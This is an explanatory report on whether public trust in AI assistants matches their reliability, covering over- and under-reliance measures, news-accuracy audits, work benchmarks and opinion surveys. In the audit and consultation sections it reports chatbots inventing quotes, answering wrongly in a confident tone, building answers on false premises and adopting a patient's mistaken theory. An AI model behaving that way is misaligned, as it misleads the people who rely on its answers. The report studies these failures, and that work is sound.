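# Does public trust in AI match its reliability, and which AI risks should come first?

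## What do trust, reliance and reliability mean, and how are they compared?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers study it because people now take medical, legal and personal advice from AI assistants (chatbots that run on large language models), and that advice is sometimes wrong. Whether people trust an assistant too much or too little depends on its reliability, meaning how often it does a given task correctly under the conditions in which people use it.

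Trust is also part of a wider argument about which AI risks should come first. Some people prioritize present harms, such as the false information, discrimination, fraud and misplaced reliance that AI systems already cause. Others prioritize loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct powerful AI systems.

### Attitude, behaviour and track record

Trust is an attitude, which researchers study by asking people about it, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, which they can observe. Much of this vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on how people work with machines. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI, separating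 the willingness to accept vulnerability from whether people act on the advice.

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention becomes action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person with little trust in a system may still have to rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time, lighten their workload or explore what it can do.

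People whose attitudes suggest complacency towards automation can be better than others at detecting its failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that compared people with high and low scores on a questionnaire about such complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) distinguish the two because people can reject a safe system outright and have confidence in an unsafe one. Reliability is only part of trustworthiness. Lee and See list three grounds for trusting automation: its performance (which includes reliability), the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. A program that recommends sound investments, but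 only those that pay its owner a commission, could be highly reliable without deserving much trust. Experiments still mostly use reliability, because researchers can measure it by counting right answers.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Concern about misplaced trust in machines predates chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation such as autopilots and alarms. They used "misuse" to mean over-reliance, which can lead an operator to monitor the machine poorly and miss its failures. "Disuse" meant neglecting automation that would have helped. "Abuse" meant designers and managers automating a function without regard for the people who have to work with it.

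False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who had not considered how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose, for example, that a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 1,000 checks it sounds about 11 times, and about 10 of those are false. The alarm is right in 99% of checks, but an operator may learn from experience to ignore it because it is usually wrong when it sounds.

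Lee and See give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

To describe such mismatches Lee and See used three terms, which research on AI has taken over:

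- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust above that level may lead to misuse, and trust below it to disuse.
- **Resolution** is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in the system produces only a small change in trust.
- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A person whose trust is specific might let an AI assistant tidy up a letter and still check every legal citation in it.

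When an AI system gives answers one at a time, resolution is how well a person tells its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Measuring the match

Researchers can compare reliance with reliability by varying a system's performance and measuring how much people rely on it. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared how people relied on AI support when its performance was high and when it was low. If people follow a good system more often than a poor one, their reliance at least rises with the system's reliability. But how often they follow advice overall doesn't show whether they followed the right advice.

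Another way to compare trust with reliability is to ask people how accurate they think a system is and check their answers against its record. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 images of skin lesions each, along with an AI system's melanoma score for each image. For every case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its quality, with a bonus for accurate estimates. The researchers then measured how far these judgements were from the system's actual performance on the cases each person had seen. This allows a much closer comparison than a general question about trusting AI. But participants barely distinguished between the three ratings, so it may be hard to measure trust and beliefs about accuracy separately by questionnaire.

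Most experiments on AI advice count decisions. If the task has known right answers, the researcher divides the cases by whether the AI was right and counts what the user did in each group. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines the two standard rates in this way:

over-reliance rate = cases where the user followed wrong advice ÷ all cases where the AI was wrong

under-reliance rate = cases where the user rejected right advice ÷ all cases where the AI was right

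Lower is better for both over-reliance and under-reliance, and a study needs to measure both. In *Beyond Recommender*, for example, an AI playing devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

Take 100 decisions with two options each, and an AI that is right in 80 of them.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User follows the AI | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| User rejects the AI | 10 | 5 | 15 |
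| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The user follows 70 of the AI's 80 right answers (87.5%) and 15 of its 20 wrong ones (75%), so the under-reliance rate is 12.5% and the over-reliance rate is 75%. The overall agreement rate doesn't show this difference. At 85%, it is close to the AI's accuracy of 80%, which makes the user's reliance seem to fit the system well. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the user makes 70 + 5 = 75 correct decisions, compared with 80 if they had followed the AI every time.

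The five lost answers come from a simple trade. By second-guessing the AI the user caught 5 errors and threw away 10 right answers. Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *O* for the over-reliance rate and *U* for the under-reliance rate. In a two-option task, the user beats blind acceptance only if

(1 − *a*)(1 − *O*) > *a* × *U*

The left side is the share of cases in which the user catches an error, and the right side is the share in which the user changes a right answer to a wrong one. The condition gets harder to meet as systems improve, because there are more right answers for each error. A system gives four right answers per error at 80% accuracy and 49 at 98%.

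Overall agreement with an AI is a poor guide to how many decisions a user gets right. A user who agreed with this AI in 85 cases could have made anywhere from 65 to 95 correct decisions, depending on which 85 they were. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) showed in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that if an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and a user follows it in 66.7%, the user's own accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. They noted that this range is widest when reliance equals the AI's accuracy, and narrows as reliance rises beyond that. So decision quality is most uncertain when reliance looks well calibrated, and average trust can match a system's reliability even when resolution is poor.

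### What the user thought beforehand

Agreement is also a flawed measure because a user who gives the same answer as the AI may already have held that view. Researchers therefore often ask for a first answer, show the AI's advice and then let the person revise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this. Researchers can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, they can compute the "weight of advice", which is how far the person moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the distance between that figure and their first answer. Someone who first says 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

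What counts as over-reliance also depends on whether a measure considers the person's first answer. Suppose a person starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. The traditional measure counts this as over-reliance. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure in 2023 that excludes such cases, because the advice changed nothing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise counts only cases in which the user initially disagreed with the AI.

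The difference can be large. Suppose that the user in the example first disagreed with the AI in 20 of the 80 cases where it was right, then switched to its answer in 10 and kept their own in 10. In the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, the user first disagreed in 10, then switched in 5 and kept their own answer in 5. In the other 70 cases, the user agreed with the AI from the start and did not change the answer. The totals match those in the table above, but three published ways of calculating the rates give different results.

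| Definition in | Cases in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Text to Trust* | All cases where the AI was wrong (or right) | 15/20 = 75% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| *Adjust for Trust* | Initial disagreements where the AI was wrong (or right) | 5/10 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Raees and Papangelis | All initial disagreements | 5/30 = 17% | 10/30 = 33% |

A figure for over-reliance therefore means little without its denominator. Unlike the simple rates, the middle row also shows that when this user disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer half the time, whether it was right or wrong. They were no better than chance at judging its advice, and the gap between 87.5% and 75% came entirely from what they already knew about the task.

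*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. Its "reliance level" is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. A person over-relies only if this level is higher than that of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. The framework divides the person's shortfall in performance against this ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

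In the example, an ideal user who always knew which side was right would follow the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements and make 90 correct decisions. The other 10 would be wrong because both the user and the AI start out wrong. The actual user follows the AI in 15 of the 30 disagreements, so by this definition the user *under*-relies. Yet 15 of the user's 25 errors consist of accepting wrong advice, which the ordinary count would call over-reliance. Guo and colleagues object to the conventional definition because of this kind of contradiction. An ideal user who could follow the AI only 15 times would still make 85 correct decisions. So of the 15 correct answers the actual user loses against the ideal, 5 are lost by following the AI too seldom and 10 by following it in the wrong cases.

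This distinction matters in real data too. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust AI less would have done little for them, because they needed help spotting the questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

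### Objections to the measures

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argued in October that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts which researchers measure in largely the same way. Calibration is about how well a person's attitude fits the system, while appropriate reliance is about what people do with its advice, but researchers have used how often a user agrees with an AI to measure both. The criticism seems fair, because nobody in the 100-case example asked the user about trust, and the 85% agreement could come from a confident person or from a sceptical one in a hurry. Counting decisions measures only reliance, so researchers who want to draw conclusions about trust have to measure the user's attitude as well.

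Benk and Sokol's larger objection is that calibration presupposes known right answers and settled goals. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool for a path as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. By the usual measure nothing went wrong, because the recommendation was accurate and the hiker followed it, but that measure leaves out the possibility that distance was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a useful aim for well-defined problems but object to its use elsewhere. They extend this objection to Guo and colleagues, whose ideal decision-maker also needs a problem with known stakes.

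Reliance on AI assistants is hard to judge because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, a conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice, a reply can be partly right, and advice about a career or a relationship has no agreed correct answer. For such uses, they would say a person over-relies if they depend on the assistant and do not get the result they wanted. This definition covers far more of what people do with assistants, but it also counts a sensible decision to rely on one as over-reliance if it ends badly through bad luck. For factual questions, the researchers also suggest planting errors in a system's answers and plotting how often people rely on it against how often it is right.

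The existing experiments mostly use tasks with answers that can be checked, such as sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 recruited people without special expertise, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Their rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are most informative about laypeople doing tasks of this kind.

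## How reliable are today's AI systems?

An AI system's reliability depends on the task, so no single accuracy figure describes it. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, scores 74.2% on a set of very hard academic questions but completes only 41.3% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, according to the company's page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics while trailing an Anthropic model in software engineering.

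The same test can rank two models differently depending on how it is scored. On one test of office work in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 beats the company's Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% on a checklist, but Opus 5.5 is ahead on a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Reliability also varies with how a question is worded and who asks it, and it changes with each new model.

### Answers about the news

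The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published one of the largest audits of AI answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). For the audit, 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main results cover 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions, which the broadcasters asked in 14 languages in May and June 2025.

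The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of these answers. About 31% had a serious sourcing problem, such as a citation that did not support the claim, and 20% had a major accuracy issue. In late May, for example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes, and some quotes were invented. Perplexity attributed words to a trade union and to Birmingham City Council that the BBC could not find anywhere.

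The 45% includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing or useless source, so it is not an error rate, although the headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives that impression. Gemini also raises the total, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. When only accuracy issues are counted, the four were nearly level, at 18% to 22% of answers.

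The accuracy and context of answers depended more on the question than on the assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The audit has several limits. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The graders worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, although they did not know which assistant had written each answer. Nobody graded a journalist's or a search engine's answers to the same questions. The results describe free products from mid-2025, and the figures were already going out of date. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen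 from 51% in a smaller BBC audit six months earlier to 37% in this one. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. That is about one error in 22 questions for Gemini 3 Flash and one in seven for GPT-5. But multiple choice is easier than ordinary use, where there are no answer options. When the researchers asked one day's questions both ways, accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without them.

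Over 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot's search found no relevant source or found one with different details. This affected Hindi most, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. For instance, when asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, a chatbot might answer 10% to 12%, based on an English source, when the BBC Hindi story said 7%. The test may exaggerate the problem for users in India because all the queries came from servers in the United States.

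Chatbots seem to be especially unreliable on elections. The firm Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on various topics, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An audit in October 2026 asked narrower questions about how to vote. It found that 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% were wrong in a way that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's report on the audit, puts the error rate on voting questions at one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

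People can't judge whether to stop using a chatbot from its error rate alone, since the alternatives make mistakes too. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

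### The wording and the person asking

An accurate chatbot can become unreliable when a question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real news events. For example, the BBC reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in a conservative plan. The researchers altered the question to ask for the Heritage Foundation's estimate instead. A chatbot could choose 53% or answer, correctly, that it had too little information.

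| | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on altered questions | False details noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

The first column covers all six languages and the others cover only English, but the four models also got 88% to 96% of ordinary questions right in English. GPT-5 accepted the false detail and built its answer on it 64% of the time, so this is one measure of how readily a model states invented facts. Claude noticed 78% of the false details but still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The test used only 100 of these questions per model. The researchers wrote them to mislead, so the results show how far accuracy can fall, and accidental mistakes in everyday questions may lower it less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

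People also describe their own problems in misleading ways. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated this with 1,273 cases from a question set based on the American medical licensing exam. One AI model played the patient and another the doctor. In the standard version, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed a plausible wrong answer, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the doctor model chose one of four answers.

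Accuracy fell in all six main models. ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo dropped from 64.0% to 25.0%, the same as random guessing. GPT-4o dropped from 82.3% to 73.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%. Between 47% and 81% of the models' errors came from adopting the patient's own theory. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one-third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That baseline is probably too low, because they chose the most plausible wrong option as the patient's theory, but that choice could hardly explain a share as high as 81%.

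Telling the doctor model to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, and telling it to separate facts from opinions step by step made four of the six models worse. The o1-mini model, which unlike the others works through a problem before it answers, did much better. Its accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the simulated patient was unusually stubborn and fluent in medical language, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current assistants. The experiment does show that a test with neutral descriptions can overstate how well a model will do with real patients, who often arrive with a theory about what is wrong. Reliability can depend on the user in other ways too. Suzgun and colleagues cite work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found chatbots less accurate for people with weaker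 English or from outside the United States.

### From one run to the next

AI assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. These differences are hardly visible in average scores. Zuo and colleagues ran each consultation three times, and the models' overall accuracy typically varied by less than one percentage point between runs. In the news test, the standard deviation of daily accuracy for the five strongest chatbots was between one and three percentage points, about what one would expect by chance with 150 new questions a day.

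But a model's average score can stay steady while many of its individual answers change. Suppose a model had an independent 64% chance of answering each of the 1,273 medical questions correctly on every run. Its overall score would typically move by only about 1.3 points from one run to the next, but about 46% of its answers would switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Real models are surely more consistent than this, but only a question-by-question comparison of their answers would show how much more. Consistency matters to someone who asks about a symptom once and acts on the reply.

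### Doing whole jobs

On longer pieces of work, AI has improved very quickly from a low base. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answering) complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In Anthropic's results from November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Fable 5.2's score was more than double the 17.9% of the previous version, Fable 5.1, but its work still fell short of the professional standard on most projects.

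The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In a second round in November, which included newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

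The best model could therefore earn 82% of the marks and still produce nothing that Epoch would accept from its staff. The acceptance rate is more useful than the score to an employer who wants to hand over a job without checking it. Epoch's tasks are few and come from one organization, whose staff set the standard, so they can't give a success rate for office work in general. But they help explain why high test scores may not carry over to a job. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests.

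Any such figure also goes out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because small error rates compound. If each of a task's *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

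| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

By the same arithmetic, a small gain per step can greatly improve the overall result. If every freelance project in the Remote Labor Index had 100 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 96.4% to 99.1% would raise the success rate for whole projects from 2.5% to 41.3%. Likewise, if a long answer makes 20 factual claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, about a third of such answers will contain at least one error. This is one reason the share of answers with an error, which Forum AI reported, can look so much worse than the share of simple questions that a chatbot gets wrong.

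Real errors are rarely independent, however. With an average error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake could be anything from 0%, if every attempt contains exactly one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in one attempt out of a hundred. Agents can also check their work. If errors were independent, an agent that fixed half of them would succeed about 61% of the time instead of 37%. But an unnoticed early mistake may ruin all the work that follows.

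### Whether models' confidence matches their accuracy

Errors would matter less if assistants reliably signalled when they were unsure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The news audits assessed confidence from wording and refusals, not stated percentages, and on that evidence assistants sound much more confident than they should.

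In the EBU and BBC audit, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), but a fifth of their answers to the shared questions had major accuracy issues. The journalists repeatedly noted wrong answers given in a confident tone. When the Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it answered that none had been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Suzgun and colleagues' altered questions included an option saying there was too little information, but GPT-5 still answered wrongly about four times in five.

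Citations are not much help in judging accuracy either. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers to Suzgun and colleagues' ordinary questions, and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7%, but Gemini 3 Pro was almost nine points more accurate. Users also can't count on a model to judge its own work. In Epoch's November test, the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Researchers at OpenAI, whom the EBU and BBC report quotes, say models guess when unsure because of the way developers train and test them. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly then earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when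 the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

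## What do surveys show about public trust, and does it follow reliability?

In the largest international survey of attitudes to AI, two-thirds of people said they use it regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. This trust follows reliability only loosely. It differs greatly between countries where people use many of the same products, and Americans became more worried about AI as it improved. But most surveys don't measure how often people expect AI to be right. Their questions also cover safety, companies' motives and AI's effects on society, so people can distrust AI without thinking it inaccurate.

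### The main surveys

The largest survey comes from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which helped fund it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked how willing people were to trust AI, in general and in particular uses. Overall, 46% were at least somewhat willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Trust was highest for AI in healthcare, at 52%, while 44% were willing to trust generative AI tools such as ChatGPT.

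In March and April 2025, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries for its yearly poll on AI products and services. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said the products made them nervous.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that recruited people at random. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up to, because they can be badly biased. In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center ran one of them, with 1,320 adults. The table shows the other four, including one by Pew Research Center (2026) and one by Bentley University and Gallup, which also appears in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

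| Survey in 2026 | Adults | Answers compared | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| Bentley University and Gallup, May | 3,270 | AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, October | 2,545 | AI is "extremely bad" or "extremely good" for society | 17% | 2% |

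Much of the variation comes from differences in the answer choices. In the Gallup survey, 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and in Pew's, 37% were equally concerned and excited. In Quinnipiac's, 89% chose one side or the other, which helps explain why the share expecting more good than harm was almost four times as large as in Gallup's. None of these four questions mentions trust.

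### What the questions measure

Gillespie and colleagues found that more people consider AI capable than consider it safe. On average, 65% agreed that AI systems give accurate, reliable output and a helpful service, but only 52% agreed that they are safe, secure and ethically sound. The pattern was similar across countries. In Finland, for example, half thought AI systems provide a helpful service and a third thought they are safe and secure to use.

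The study's main trust measure also combines willingness to rely on a system's output with willingness to share information with it. Someone who thinks a chatbot gives excellent medical advice but won't tell it about their own illness would count as less trusting, even though they have no complaint about its accuracy.

Other questions are about the people behind the technology. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. For *The AI Trust Report* (2026), Morning Consult asked people whether they trust an AI brand "to do the right thing". In a CBS News poll, large majorities thought AI companies' reasons for encouraging people to use AI include gaining power and replacing workers. Making a model more accurate would do little to change these answers.

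Opinions about institutions also seem to affect general trust. In a statistical model that Gillespie and colleagues fitted to their data, the strongest predictor of trust was whether people thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organizations that develop and use AI. How much people knew about AI and how much they expected to benefit from it were weaker predictors. The model uses a single survey, so it can't establish what causes trust. But this result is a reason to doubt that people who say they distrust AI are mainly thinking of wrong answers.

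Answers to survey questions about concern over AI also reflect fears about jobs. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center. Greater reliability can make this fear worse. A bookkeeper who sees AI do the accounts correctly has more reason to worry about losing their job than one who sees it make mistakes. A rise in concern is therefore weak evidence that people think AI has become less reliable.

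### Attitudes over time

Roser notes that the ratio of concerned to excited Americans in Pew's surveys rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. The surveys in between show that the change was sudden. The 2021 and 2026 figures alone make it look as if trust fell steadily while reliability rose, because AI became far more capable over those years.

| Pew Research Center survey | More concerned | More excited | Ratio |
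|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 2.1 |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 2.5 |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 5.2 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 4.6 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 5.0 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 5.8 |

Concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since. Pew worded the question differently in 2021 but got almost the same result in December 2022, so the wording probably made little difference. The increase in the ratio over the past year is not meaningful, because it comes mostly from a one-point fall in the share who are excited, which is within the survey's 1.8-point margin of error.

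Ipsos found a similar jump internationally. In the data that Stanford HAI collected, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2025. AI systems improved greatly after 2023, but neither survey shows a matching change in unease.

A fall in trust can bring it closer to AI's actual reliability if people expected too much at first. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and again in 2024. The share willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who considered it trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. The researchers suggest that people who used AI more learned about its limits, such as its tendency to invent facts.

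This explanation is plausible, but it probably doesn't account for most of the jump in American concern. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that only 33% of US adults had ever used a chatbot by the summer of 2024, a year after the jump, so most Americans could not yet have learned about chatbots' mistakes from their own use. What people mean by "AI" may also have changed, from the software behind film recommendations and voice assistants to chatbots that answer questions on any subject.

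Other questions give different trends. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Ipsos's surveys, the share of respondents who agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. AI kept improving throughout, so public opinion seems to follow its progress on some questions but not on others.

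Young Americans use AI more than older people, but they have recently turned against it fastest. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. They might have noticed more errors, but they might also be more worried about work, since the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points in the past year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also found that, for the first time, most adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI.

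### Beliefs about particular tasks

Gallup also asked whether AI performs particular tasks better than, worse than or about as well as people, which is closer to asking about reliability. The answers changed in a different direction from general attitudes. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI is worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI does these tasks about as well as people. The share who said AI is better than people at helping students with homework rose from 26% to 29%.

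These shifts are small compared with AI's progress, and Americans still rated AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both years. They may be right about some tasks. For example, the best AI agent still falls short of professionals on most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A person could therefore have correctly answered "worse than people" in both 2025 and 2026 without noticing one of the largest improvements that researchers have measured.

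The comparison is harder for medical advice. Zuo and colleagues tested older models in simulated consultations and did not compare them with human doctors. "Medical advice" also ranges from the dose of a common painkiller to the diagnosis of a rare disease, and AI could easily be better than a typical doctor at one and worse at the other. At best, the answers to Gallup's survey can show whether beliefs are moving in the right direction.

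Some evidence suggests that the public's beliefs about AI's abilities lag behind reality. In forecasts that Stanford HAI reports, the public and AI experts gave similar answers to questions about AI's capabilities in only 9% of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Both sets of answers are predictions, so they show a lag only if the experts turn out to be more accurate.

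### Trust in news summaries

AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports a BBC survey in which just over a third of UK adults said they trust AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. The BBC published the survey in October 2025 alongside its audit with the EBU, in which 20% of assistants' answers about the news had a major accuracy issue. According to the announcement, many people assume AI news summaries are accurate "when they are not".

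But the share of people who trust summaries can't be compared directly with the share of summaries that are accurate, because people decide for themselves what counts as trust. Suppose that 80% of summaries are accurate, which is roughly what the audit would imply if summaries are as accurate as answers. If trusting summaries means expecting most of them to be right, everyone should trust them, and about two-thirds of adults are too sceptical. If it means expecting at least 95% of them to be right, nobody should trust them, and about a third of adults are too trusting.

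The difference between age groups is easier to interpret. Unless younger adults use better products or ask easier questions, people of different ages trust equally reliable summaries to different degrees. In that case, at least one group's trust doesn't match the summaries' reliability, though the survey can't show which group's.

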